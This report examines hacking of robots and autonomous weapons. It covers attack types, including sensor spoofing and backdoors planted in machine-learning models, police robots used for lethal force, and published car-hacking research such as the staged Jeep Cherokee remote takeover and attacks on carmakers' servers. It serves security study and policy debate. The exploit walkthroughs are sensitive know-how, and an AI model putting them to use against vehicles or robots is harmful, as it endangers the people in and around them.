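# Hacking of autonomous systems and the security of robots given lethal roles

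## What it means to hack a machine, and what a lethal role is

Robot security is the part of computer security that deals with machines that move. Intruders can read, change or delete files on an office computer, and they may also be able to make a robot drive, lift or strike. People without authorization have taken over cars, drones, vacuum cleaners and humanoid robots. Armies, and in one case a police force, have used robots to kill. The question is how far evidence from takeovers of ordinary machines applies to machines that can kill, especially weapons that act without a person supervising them.

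Specialists have mostly studied hacking and autonomous weapons separately. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Vignard noted that governments discussed autonomous weapons in one UN forum and cyber operations in another, with almost no experts in common. As a result, the meanings of words like "hack" and "autonomous" have drifted, so this section defines them before the report looks at any evidence.

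### A robot as a loop

A robot works in a loop that often repeats many times a second. Sensors such as cameras and microphones measure the surroundings, a computer uses the measurements to make a decision, and motors carry it out. This changes the surroundings a little, and the sensors measure again. Operators send orders to the robot over a command link, which can be a radio, cable or network connection. Firmware, the robot's built-in software, runs its hardware, for instance by setting how much current goes to a wheel.

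A bomb-disposal robot is one of the simplest examples. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* lists 17 remote-controlled ground robots, five of them out of order. One model, the Remotec F6A, can climb stairs, lift 65 pounds with its arm and use a range of tools. Bomb technicians can also fit a robot with a disrupter, a water-filled tube that they fire from a safe distance to break open a suspicious package. The operator watches the video and works the controls, so a person makes nearly all the decisions. The onboard computer mostly sends video to the operator and carries out the operator's movement commands.

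Even so, an outsider has several places to try. The most obvious is the radio, because its signals reach anyone in range. The operator's console is also a computer, and may recently have been connected to an office network. An intruder may be able to use the same route that technicians use to load new firmware. The camera takes in any light that reaches it, including light an attacker has arranged. The robot's chips and code could also have been tampered with before delivery, while they were with suppliers the police never met. Replacing the radio with a cable mostly closes the first opening but leaves the others.

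Together these openings make up the robot's attack surface, which is all the points at which an outsider can send something into the system. An opening may contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make the system do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. People often treat the two words as synonyms, and the dictionary entry for "exploit" that Vignard quotes covers both, but a vulnerability can exist for years before anyone has an exploit for it. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before its discovery, whether or not anyone had an exploit for it during that time.

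A system is compromised when an unauthorised party can read, alter or command its behaviour. A takeover is a compromise that gives the attacker command of the machine's movement or other physical functions. If a police robot broadcasts unencrypted video and a stranger down the street is watching it, the robot is compromised. The stranger may learn where every officer is standing, but he cannot move the robot. If the robot also acts on any well-formed driving command from anyone, the stranger can drive it. Such a robot lacks authentication, the check that a command or an update comes from someone entitled to send it. Reports of "hacked robots" do not always make clear whether a compromise was also a takeover. The difference is large for an armed machine, though a compromise that only leaks soldiers' positions can get people killed too.

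### Four kinds of attack

The word "hacking" covers at least four different things, and they differ in which part of the loop the attacker touches.

An attacker who breaks into the software can run their own instructions on the robot's computer or on the console that controls it. The machine may then do anything its hardware permits. The best-known case of physical damage from a software attack is Stuxnet, a malicious program that got into Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. As Vignard recounts, it destroyed numerous centrifuges by making them spin out of control.

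An attacker who captures a robot's command link can control the robot without changing its software. The robot carries out orders as its designers intended, but the orders come from the attacker. The attack requires only a link with weak or no authentication, so it can work even if the navigation code and motor controllers have no flaws.

An attacker can also deceive a machine's sensors without touching its software or communications link. One method is spoofing, or sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal. Another is the adversarial input, an object, image or text made so that a machine-learning model misreads it. Vignard gives the standard example of a stop sign altered so that a car's neural network classifies it as a yield or speed-limit sign, and the car acts on the mistake. The sign may still look ordinary to a person.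 How much such deception matters depends on whether a person or a computer interprets the sensor data. A false picture from the bomb-disposal robot has to fool a trained officer, who can hesitate, move the camera or phone a colleague, whereas a computer controlling a machine by itself can act on its misreading immediately.

The last kind is tampering before delivery, so that the machine arrives already compromised. Someone at a supplier, or someone who has broken into one, plants a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system or a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Corrupting the data a machine-learning model learns from also belongs here, since the damage is done before the owner switches anything on. Attackers have many opportunities to tamper. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of US research workshops, found that developers of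 autonomous systems rely on open-source software and on a supply chain too deep for them to control, and that the finished systems inherit the vulnerabilities of their parts. Most flaws are honest mistakes, but a buyer who cannot inspect the parts will have trouble telling these from deliberate tampering, and an attacker can exploit both.

Attackers can combine these methods. A backdoor from the factory may later let someone into the software, and a captured link may carry a poisoned update. It is still useful to separate the methods because a defence against one can be useless against another. For example, even strong authentication does not stop a camera from misreading a sign.

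All four can also affect many machines at once, whereas ordinary sabotage, such as cutting a brake line, disables only one. Identical software has identical flaws, so a vulnerability in one type of weapon is present in every copy, as Vignard points out. Engineers call the failure of many units at once from a shared cause a common-mode failure. Armies could reduce this risk by buying a variety of systems with different code, but those systems may not work together. Vignard treats this as a trade-off for militaries to balance rather than a problem they can solve.

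### What does not count as hacking

Jamming means drowning a signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. It takes control away from the operator without giving it to anybody else. A jammed bomb-disposal robot probably stops. A jammed weapon's behavior depends on how its designers programmed it to respond to a lost link, and some possible responses, such as continuing the attack, are much worse than stopping. Still, the jammer has not chosen the outcome in the way that someone with command of the machine would.

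A malfunction involves no adversary. Parts break, programmers make errors, and programs that each work correctly sometimes produce nonsense together. Vignard retells how two online booksellers' automatic pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology textbook that normally cost under $40 was priced at more than $23 million.

A malfunction and an attack can look alike from the outside. If an autonomous weapon struck its own side, Vignard expects that its owners might have to ground every weapon of that type while investigators worked out whether the cause was a fault, human error or an enemy. Machine learning makes this harder, because a system can behave strangely while working properly. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made a good move so strange that experts called it "non-human". Operators who have grown used to such surprises are less able to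 treat strange behaviour as a sign of an intruder.

Misuse by the rightful owner is also not hacking, because hacking depends on whether the owner gave permission. A police department that uses its own robot to hurt someone has not hacked it, however wrong the decision, since every command came from a person entitled to send it. A stranger who logs in with a stolen password has hacked the robot, because a valid login is only evidence of the owner's permission, which he never had. A technician who secretly installs his own code on his employer's machines has hacked them too.

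That test leaves some awkward cases. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Vignard quotes, uses "behavioral hacking" to mean using a system's predictable behaviour to trick it into acting a certain way. For example, if a patrol robot always halts when a person stands in front of it, a burglar can get in by having a friend stand there. The sensors are accurate, the code has no bug, and no one has sent a false signal. Calling this a hack seems a stretch, since the owner did want the robot to halt for people. An enemy could use much the same trick on an armed machine that fires on any vehicle of a certain shape and heat, by arranging for a bus to match. This case counts as sensor deception, because the owner never allowed an attack on a bus. The distinction is fine, and reasonable people could draw it elsewhere.

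### Autonomous weapons and the place of the human

An autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". "Engage" here means attack. The definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that works to uphold the laws of war. The ICRC's 2021 position used a shorter wording, describing weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention".

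The 2026 paper explains the key phrase about intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors trigger a strike whenever they detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines do, and so do the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, when set to fire by themselves. A drone that flies itself to a target chosen by a person does not, because the ICRC excludes autonomy in navigation and in locking on to pre-defined targets. The drones in Ukraine therefore qualify only where software selects the target. Autonomy alone does not make a weapon hackable. A simple pressure mine is fully autonomous, but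 it has no command link or software, so two of the four attacks cannot be used against it.

Writers usually classify weapons by the role a person plays in their attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only interrupt it. With the human out of the loop, a person can do neither. The bomb-disposal robot is an extreme case of the first category because its operator makes every decision. Autonomous weapons, as the ICRC defines them, fall into the other two. Most are currently in the second, since the ICRC says that an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time, and that many are fixed in place. In the same paper, the ICRC warns that militaries are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and what they target.

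The categories describe what a person is able to do, which may be less than what is described in the manual. Vignard argues that if a supervisor can no longer act in time or understand what the machine is doing, its designers have in effect removed the human. A weapon officially classed as having a human on the loop can therefore operate with the human out of the loop.

### How a robot gets a lethal role

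A lethal role is a task in which a machine is meant or allowed to kill, even if its makers designed it for something else. The definition includes such uses because police in Dallas killed a gunman in July 2016 with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot.

Micah Xavier Johnson, aged 25, had shot dead five police officers and was holding out in a building in downtown Dallas. Negotiators talked to him for hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman* (2016) reports that he then started firing again, and that officers sent in a small remote-controlled robot with an explosive device on its arm and detonated the device beside him. The police chief, David Brown, said that other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016) puts the charge at about one pound.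 The robot was a Remotec bomb-disposal machine, related to those in the San Francisco inventory. The exact model is less certain, because the department named one in its first statement and another two days later, as Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect* reported.

Nobody hacked that robot, and a human was in the loop throughout. It matters here because the department, in the middle of a standoff, turned a machine for saving people from bombs into one for killing with a bomb. The robot's radio, firmware and console presumably stayed the same, so its attack surface did not change, but a successful attacker could now have done more harm with it. Any judgement about whether the robot was secure enough would have been based on its old job.

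Six years later, San Francisco tried to set rules in advance. A new state law required California police departments to list their military-style equipment and get approval for its use, and on November 29, 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors passed a policy that let police use robots for deadly force in extreme circumstances. The vote was 8 to 3, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), in which the police chief called such use "a last resort option". The trade magazine Government Fleet reported that only three senior officers could have authorised it. The police wanted to be able to use robots as Dallas had, without putting guns on them.

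The board reversed its approval a week later, voting on December 6 to ban lethal use. The vote followed protests, and complaints from some supervisors that the public had had too little time to discuss the policy. The Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reported that the board also sent the question back to a committee and could still allow lethal use in limited cases.

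It has not done so. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) policy that took effect in January 2023 contains the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option", and so does the version on the department's website in 2026. In June 2026 the supervisors voted 11 to 0 to approve the department's annual equipment report and the continued use of the equipment it describes (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, 2026). The ban remains in force, but it only restricts how the robots are used, and the department still has them, along with their arms and disrupters.

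Elsewhere in the United States the rules are patchy, and several were moving in 2026:

- In New York, police policy forbids arming robots. A city council member has proposed to make that permanent, though her bill would not cover drones, as CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reported.
- In New Orleans, a drone manual that was online in June 2026 let the police superintendent approve weapons in writing. The version of July 1 bans them outright. The department told 404 Media that the earlier one was a draft.
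- In Massachusetts, Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would make it a crime to build, sell or operate an armed robot, with exceptions that include the armed forces and, for police, bomb disposal and the destruction of property under an imminent threat to life. It covers machines that act on commands, on sensor data or on both, so it would catch remote-controlled and autonomous robots alike. The House passed it in May 2026, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) showed it still with a Senate committee at the end of August.

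Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, at the end of November, that no laws protect US residents from armed police drones and robots. San Francisco is an exception, but the claim may be close to true of most places. His organisation, the digital-rights group EFF, had argued in June that manufacturers' promises, which can change, restrain the arming of police drones more than any law does. Also in June, the chief executive of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, called it "misguided" for a company to write policies against arming its products. He was answering a question about military customers, but EFF fears that the police will come next. EFF also reported that a company planned to use schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn to test drones built to crash into attackers or spray them with irritants.

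Killings by police robot have remained rare. Dallas was still the only one on record in December 2022, according to Government Fleet, and the Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023) noted in its headline the following summer that "killer robots" had not been very active. But police still improvise new uses for robots, and this can take little equipment, as it did in Dallas. In June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento taped a magnet to a drone, flew it into a garage and pulled a knife out of a man's hand, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026). No one died, and the man turned out to be in an altered state of consciousness rather than lying in wait.

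### The argument from hacking

The Policing Project, a group at New York University that works on police accountability, lists two operational worries about arming police robots: the weapons could misfire, and "bad actors" could hack them. People raise the second worry about military robots too, and some rest a general case on it, namely that robots should not have lethal roles, least of all without human supervision. Written out, that case has five premises:

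1. Outsiders can take over connected machines.
2. Robots share the features that make such takeovers possible.
3. Armed robots share those features too.
4. Removing the human makes a takeover worse.
5. Defences do not lower the risk enough.

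## What car hacking has shown about remote takeover

Cars supply most of the public evidence for the first premise, that outsiders can take over connected machines. Researchers have been breaking into them openly since 2010, and a car is heavy and fast enough for a takeover to kill. The results are easy to overstate because headlines tend to use "hacking a car" whether researchers have turned the steering wheel from a distance or only unlocked the doors.

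### One network for the radio and the brakes

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units. One manages the engine, another the anti-lock brakes, and others the locks, the airbags and the radio. They have to share information because many features involve several of them. For example, the radio gets louder as the car speeds up, and seat belts tighten when a crash looks likely. Carmakers connect the units to a shared cable, usually a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, instead of running a wire between every pair.

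Each unit broadcasts short messages to every other unit on the bus. A message contains a label for its subject, such as engine speed or a request to brake, and a few bytes of data, but no proof of who sent it. Many messages end in a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message, but this only detects garbled data. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate the right checksum for a false message. The brake unit therefore can't tell whether a request came from the collision-avoidance system or the radio.

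In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, security researchers Valasek and Miller (2015) recall making a 2010 Toyota Prius brake by sending a flood of false brake requests. The real collision-avoidance unit kept reporting that there was no need to brake, but the brake unit acted on whichever kind of message arrived more often.

Most cars have more than one bus, but on the car tested in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011), an intruder who compromised any unit with access to any bus, even the CD player, could compromise the whole vehicle. A few units sit on two buses and pass messages between them, and an intruder who reprograms one of these can cross from one bus to the other. People in the industry told the researchers that carmakers had separated the buses more often for bandwidth and ease of assembly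 than for security.

### From a cable to a phone call

In the first of these experiments, in 2010, Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected a computer by cable to a car's internal network. They did not name the car, but Valasek and Miller believe it was a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. They falsified the speedometer reading, shut off the engine, and applied or released individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics answered that anyone who can get inside a car with a laptop can also cut the brake line. Checkoway and colleagues, who included Koscher and others from the same groups, called this objection justified and set out to test whether they could attack a car without plugging into it.

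The researchers tested a moderately priced sedan whose maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of them that year. They listed the ways outside data enters a car and examined several in depth. They altered a song file so that it played perfectly on a PC but triggered a flaw in the car's CD player and sent messages of their choosing over the car's internal data bus. They also found that the device mechanics plug into a car to diagnose faults accepted commands from anyone on the garage's wireless network. They wrote a program that could spread from one such device to the next and infect each car a mechanic connected.

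Bluetooth offered two more ways into the car. An attacker could use a malicious app on a phone the owner had already paired with the car. Without such a phone, an attacker could guess the pairing code, and the driver would see no sign of it. In three trials, guessing the code took between 15 minutes and 13.5 hours with the car running nearby.

The longest-range attack was made by telephone. The car had a built-in mobile connection for calling for help after a crash, and its software was supposed to check that a caller was the maker's own call centre. An error in the check let certain wrong answers through, so an attacker who kept calling would get in after about 128 calls on average. The attack was sent as sound, and in one version the researchers dialled the car from an office phone and played a recording into the receiver from an iPod.

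Several of these flaws occurred where one supplier's product connected to another's. The modem software, for instance, could deliver messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but the code linking it to the rest of the unit assumed none would be longer than about 100, a mismatch that the people who wrote either piece might not notice.

Once the researchers had compromised a car, they could command it over the internet. They had two cars more than 1,000 miles apart respond to a single command, which for safety only made them chime. They also staged a theft in which the compromised car unlocked its doors, started its engine and released its gear lock, and an accomplice with no technical skill drove it forward and back. He went no further because the researchers did not want to break the steering lock. The claim that a distant attacker could work the brakes was a short inference from two results. The team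 knew from tests with a cable which messages operated the brakes, and it had shown that a remote intruder could send any message. The remote demonstrations they describe were milder than that.

Neither university study named the car or published its methods in detail, and carmakers remained doubtful. With a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, Valasek and Miller repeated the cabled attacks on a Ford Escape and the Prius and published their tools. They also took control of the steering. In 2011 hardly any cars let a computer turn the wheel, but newer ones could park themselves, which required the steering unit to accept commands over the bus. Toyota replied that its concern was wireless hacking from outside the vehicle, and that it believed its systems were "robust and secure".

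### The Jeep Cherokee

Valasek and Miller then looked for a car they could attack without touching it. They compared the designs of many models and picked three, including the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, that had numerous entry points, a simple internal network and plenty of computer-controlled features. The Jeep was therefore a more promising target than a typical car. They bought a Cherokee and left it unaltered.

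The attack went through four stages:

1. **Reaching the car.** The Jeep's entertainment unit had a connection to Sprint's mobile network. A service meant for programs inside the unit to exchange messages was, by mistake, also open to that network. The researchers expected Sprint to block traffic between its customers' devices, and it did not. From Pittsburgh, Valasek could contact the Jeep in St. Louis.
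2. **Running their own software.** The open service asked for no password, and one of its functions was designed to run whatever command it received. Valasek and Miller called this stage trivial. They now controlled the radio, the heating and the screen, and could track the car.
3. **Crossing to the bus.** The chip they controlled could not put arbitrary messages on the CAN bus, but a second chip in the same unit could. They used the first to replace the second one's firmware, and nothing in the unit checked that the new version came from the manufacturer. The change took about 25 seconds and involved a restart that the driver might notice. A mistake would have ruined the unit.
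4. **Moving the machinery.** Ordinary messages worked the locks, the turn signals and the rev counter. To stop the engine, disable the brakes or steer, the researchers needed diagnostic messages, the kind a mechanic's equipment sends.

Most control units ignore diagnostic messages when the car is travelling faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour, which limited what the researchers could do. The trick that had worked on the Prius failed on the Jeep, because the Jeep's brake unit switched off collision prevention when it received contradictory requests. The parking system, which can turn the wheel, also shut down when it received contradictory requests. To steer, the researchers first had to silence the real parking unit with a diagnostic message, so they could steer only at low speed. They suggested that an attacker who could forge the speed reading might get around this limit, but they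 did not demonstrate it.

Remotely disabling a car's transmission in fast traffic puts the car in danger even if its brakes and steering still work. CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), an official warning about the flaw, relays an account from the magazine *WIRED*, whose reporter was driving when researchers disabled the transmission remotely. The car had to be stopped and restarted before it worked normally again. The warning lists this separately from the attacks on the engine and brakes, which it describes as possible only at lower speeds.

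The same entertainment unit was in many Chrysler, Dodge and Ram vehicles. In one scan of the network, Valasek and Miller found 2,695 vehicles that appeared vulnerable. They saw only 21 of them twice, which implied that most were still uncounted, so they estimated the total at between 292,000 and 471,000. This was too low, as Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Because the attack needed nothing from the driver, and one car could scan for others, the researchers thought that someone could write a program that spread from vehicle to vehicle by itself.

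Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014, and in May 2015 they told the company that it could be reached over the mobile network, not only the car's Wi-Fi. Fiat Chrysler released a patch on July 16. *WIRED* published its article on July 21, and within three days Sprint had blocked access through its mobile network and Fiat Chrysler had begun a recall. Sprint's block protected even unpatched cars from attacks over that network, but a nearby attacker could still reach them.

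The Jeep hack showed that outsiders can take command of a connected machine. Two people took control of an unmodified, mass-produced vehicle over a mobile network, using a route that was open from anywhere in the country. This single case doesn't show how many other machines are as exposed as the Jeep was.

### Attacking the carmaker instead of the car

Many owners now lock, locate and start their cars with a phone app. The app sends the request to the carmaker's server, which checks who sent it and passes the command to the car. Anyone who fools the server can therefore use those functions without finding a flaw in the car. In *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, the security researcher Sam Curry traces his interest in these systems to a visit to a university campus. He and his friends were experimenting with an electric scooter company's app when every scooter around them turned on its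 horn and headlights for 15 minutes. They then realised that nearly every carmaker offered similar remote functions.

In June 2024 Curry and three others found that they could control key functions of a Kia car using only its number plate. The attack took about 30 seconds per car (Paganini, 2024, *Hacking Kia cars made after 2013 using just their license plate*). That November, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a Subaru administration panel. An intruder with a customer's surname and postcode could have started, stopped, locked, unlocked and located the car, and downloaded a year of its movements (Curry, *Hacking Subaru*). The flaw affected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan.

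Shah and Curry published their latest work on November 7, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the login servers of two car brands had an administration console that still accepted its default password. From there they could have taken over any customer account on those servers. They changed the login details of a test account, signed in through the normal app, and unlocked and started the car with its owner present. The owner's own app stayed logged in, so a real victim might have noticed nothing. They had the owner stand beside the car because a server's acceptance of a command "did not prove that the car had acted on it", as quoted in Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with "admin" password*. Not every report of car hacking meets this sensible standard.

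In Australia the same pair built a separate attack that began with a number plate. Shah told iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles* that getting as far in the United States had been "definitely a lot harder", because the company had put much more work into its defences there. (iTnews describes one carmaker behind two brands, where other outlets count two carmakers. Nobody has named them.)

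Server attacks of this kind reach many cars but usually give the attacker only the functions in the owner's app, which do not include braking. An audit by the Russian security company Kaspersky went further. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) reports that its researchers began with a public web application belonging to a contractor of one unnamed carmaker. A flaw in it exposed scrambled passwords, some of them weak enough to guess. The researchers used these to enter the contractor's task-tracking system, which contained details of the carmaker's telematics, the equipment that exchanges data with cars on the road. A badly configured firewall and a second contractor's login then gave them control of the telematics for all the carmaker's connected vehicles.

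One of the commands there delivered firmware updates. The researchers could use it to install altered firmware on the unit that handles a car's mobile connection, and through that unit they reached the CAN bus, the engine and the transmission. Kaspersky says an attacker could have forced gear changes or shut off the engine while the car was moving, but it describes no road test. Kaspersky also sells security products, and because it withheld the carmaker's name, outsiders can check little of its account. The route is still plausible because its last part resembles the Jeep attack, in which the attackers replaced the firmware of a unit connected to the bus and then sent messages. Unlike the Jeep attack, this one didn't require anyone to approach a car or scan for one.

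### The Volkswagen ID.4 and the wait for a fix

In November 2026 the Hungarian company PCA Cyber Security showed journalists from *The Times* an attack on a Volkswagen ID.4, an electric SUV. The attack used four flaws in the car's Bluetooth software, which Volkswagen had obtained from a supplier, OpenSynergy. According to Infobae's *Investigadores espiaron conversaciones y siguieron por GPS a un Volkswagen ID.4* (2026), the researchers tracked the car, read messages on a connected phone, and recorded the people inside through the emergency-call microphone. They also controlled the heating, wipers and sunroof. Volkswagen says that the attack could not reach the steering, brakes or accelerator and that nobody was ever in danger.

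When PCA first published the flaws in 2025, Volkswagen said that the attacker must stay within 5 to 7 metres, the ignition must be on, the system must be in pairing mode, and the user must approve the connection on the screen (TechRadar, *Bluetooth security flaws could affect thousands of Mercedes, Volkswagen, Skoda cars*). PCA warns that some devices may be open to attack before pairing, depending on how each manufacturer sets them up. Accounts of the 2026 demonstration differ. Infobae reports that the researchers worked from a computer outside the car, while Autotypos' *«Χάκαραν» αυτοκίνητο και απέκτησαν πρόσβαση στο μικρόφωνο και τις λειτουργίες του* (2026) says that they needed access to the cabin and that a second method depends on the user's cooperation.

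Volkswagen's delay in fixing the flaws is perhaps more revealing than the attack. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* says the fix took 18 months, though the wait appears to have been longer for some cars. PCA says it told Volkswagen on June 19, 2024, and OpenSynergy had patches ready that September, but Infobae reports that the update for cars with the oldest software began to arrive only around the start of November 2026, more than two years after the warning. The 18 months may be counted from a later report, since PCA added further flaws to the original ones. Volkswagen says that newer versions got the fix quickly, and that older ones required new security checks and changes to updates it had already planned. Some owners still have to visit a workshop to get the fix.

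Carmakers' servers are a more tempting target than the cars themselves, but they are also easier to repair. The two carmakers whose flaw Shah and Curry found fixed it in about two hours because they had to correct only their own servers, whereas Volkswagen had to update the software in hundreds of thousands of vehicles it had already sold.

### Which attacks reached the driving controls

A stranger who can unlock and start a parked car has taken over some of its physical functions, but he cannot run anyone over until he gets in and drives. The studies fall on different sides of that line:

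| Work | Way in | What the researchers could operate |
|---|---|---|
| Koscher and colleagues, 2010 | Cable inside the car | Engine and individual brakes |
| Checkoway and colleagues, 2011 | CD, garage equipment, Bluetooth, phone call | Any unit on the bus; they unlocked and started a car remotely |
| Valasek and Miller, 2015 | Mobile network | Transmission; engine, brakes and steering at low speed |
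| Kaspersky, 2025 | Carmaker's and contractors' servers | Engine and transmission, with no road test described |
| Shah and Curry, 2026 | Carmakers' login servers | Locks, engine start and stop |
| PCA, Volkswagen ID.4, 2026 | Bluetooth | Heating, wipers and sunroof |

A more recent result also involves steering, but the evidence for it is weaker. AutoSpies' *Hackers Discover SEVERE Vulnerability With Nissan Leaf* reports that PCA, then called PCAutomotive, broke into a 2020 Nissan Leaf over Bluetooth, moved to the mobile connection, and could then send commands to the car, including its steering, from anywhere in the world. PCA presented the work at a security conference in April 2025. A public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32063* (2026), credits PCA with finding a fault on that model that switched off the entertainment unit's firewall. The record supports the account of the break-in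 but does not cover the steering.

If the Leaf result is right, the Jeep was not an isolated case, but that doesn't mean every car with a hackable radio has hackable brakes. How far an intruder can get from the entertainment system depends on how each carmaker divides up its cars' internal networks, as The Hacker News' *PerfektBlue Bluetooth Vulnerabilities* (2025) points out, and in some cars the division is weak. The ID.4 seems to be an intermediate case. PCA got past the barrier around its entertainment system, far enough to move the wipers, but has not shown that it could affect anything the car needs for driving.

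### Demonstrations and crimes

All of this is the work of researchers, most of it on cars they owned or had permission to use. Nobody appears to have documented a malicious hacker crashing a stranger's car remotely. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no real attacks of any kind in 2011. Fiat Chrysler said in 2015 that it was not aware of any unlawful remote hack of its vehicles. SC Media's *Researchers hacked Kia cars armed with only license plate numbers* likewise reports no known unlawful use of the Kia flaw. When another researcher broke into a carmaker's dealer portal in 2025, the company investigated and found no sign of an earlier break-in, according to Mexico Business News' *API Flaws in Automaker Portal Expose Data, Enable Car Control*.

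Sceptics have a good explanation for why the danger has remained hypothetical for fifteen years, which is that attacks that reach the driving controls have been hard work. The Jeep paper followed three years of research, one of which Valasek and Miller spent just working out which messages did what in the Ford and the Toyota. The diagnostic equipment for the Jeep cost over $6,700, plus $1,800 a year for a subscription, on top of the price of the Jeep itself. Other projects have taken less time, but they were still slow. *Back connect to the connected car* (Serdyuk, 2022) gives a timeline for testing Volkswagen's ID.3 in which five months passed between the start of work and the first report to the company.

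Attacks on servers take less work. Shah and Curry spent "a couple weeks" working out how one carmaker used its login system, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*. However, they are unusually skilled, and the attack let them open doors and start engines.

The effort required is a weaker protection than it looks, because an attacker has to do most of the work only once. The Kia attack took 30 seconds per car after the research was done, and the work on one Jeep applied to every vehicle with the same entertainment unit. The research may also be getting easier. PCA counted 345 new automotive vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2026, up 30 percent from the first, and the number it rated high-severity rose from 75 to 161. These figures count discovered flaws rather than attacks. Danila Parnishchev, who heads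 security assessment at PCA, told *The Times* that AI is speeding up the discovery of bugs and that carmakers will have to fix them faster.

How much the lack of known cases shows also depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them. Fiat Chrysler had an obvious interest in the answer it gave. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Shah and Curry's write-ups neither report malicious use nor mention whether anyone looked for it. Valasek and Miller thought it might be possible to alter the Jeep's second chip while it was running, without replacing its firmware, and so leave no forensic trace, but they did not try. This doesn't show that hacking has caused undetected crashes, but an investigator who found no mechanical fault in a wrecked car might not think to examine the radio.

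Criminals do attack carmakers' systems to make money. In 2024 the security firm Kasada found about 15,000 customer accounts from three carmakers on sale for around $2 each. Hackers had taken over the accounts with automated tools, and The Record reports that buyers could use the data to commit identity theft and fraud or to pick out particular models to steal. Checkoway and colleagues had thought theft and spying were the most likely uses of their own attacks, and called the idea of terrorists disengaging the brakes of many cars at once highly speculative.

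Motive may therefore explain as much of the gap as difficulty does. A thief wants the car intact, and a fraudster gains nothing from a crash. In a war, an enemy would want to wreck the machine or turn it on its owners, and would have the money for three years of research into how to do it.

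## Whether robots share the weaknesses of cars

The car research is evidence about robots only if robots share the weaknesses that made the cars vulnerable. Four features mattered most in those attacks. Control units inside the car acted on any well-formed message, whichever unit sent it. Radios gave outsiders a way to send data in. The carmaker could send commands from its servers to the connected cars it had sold. Fixes could take months or years to reach cars already on the road. The argument is that robots have these features too, so outsiders can also take over robots.

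This argument is stronger than a loose comparison between cars and robots because it rests on a specific cause that can be looked for in robots. It still can't prove that any particular robot is hackable, because none of the four features lets an attacker in by itself. Valasek and Miller relied on two of them, the Jeep's mobile connection and an internal network that accepted commands without checking their source, but they also needed a service that had been left open to Sprint's network by mistake. The two features let them use that mistake to take control of a moving car. It is therefore worth checking both whether robots have these features and whether anyone has used them to make a robot move.

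### Early tests on surgical and factory robots

Researchers began testing robots for similar weaknesses soon after the first car results. In 2015 Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington, one of whom had also worked on the car studies, attacked the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. They placed themselves on the network between the operator's console and the robot while people used its arms to move small blocks around a pegboard. By delaying, dropping or changing commands, they made the arms jerky and hard to control, and they could also take control of the arms themselves. Another attack repeatedly triggered the robot's automatic emergency stop, which would leave a surgeon unable to continue an operation.

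In 2017, Davide Quarta and colleagues examined the controller of an industrial robot arm. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) recounts that they found backdoors in its firmware and ways around its authentication. Mayoral-Vilches thinks no amount of abstract modelling would have predicted these flaws. Quarta's group also showed that an intruder could make the arm slightly inaccurate, enough to spoil the products, or make the operator's screen report a safe state when the arm was not in one.

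Each of these studies covered one machine. The security company IOActive (2026) says its researchers assessed over a dozen robots in 2017, from several makers including SoftBank and Universal Robots. They found nearly 50 vulnerabilities, then exploited some in collaborative robots, which work beside people without a cage.

### The robot's version of the CAN bus

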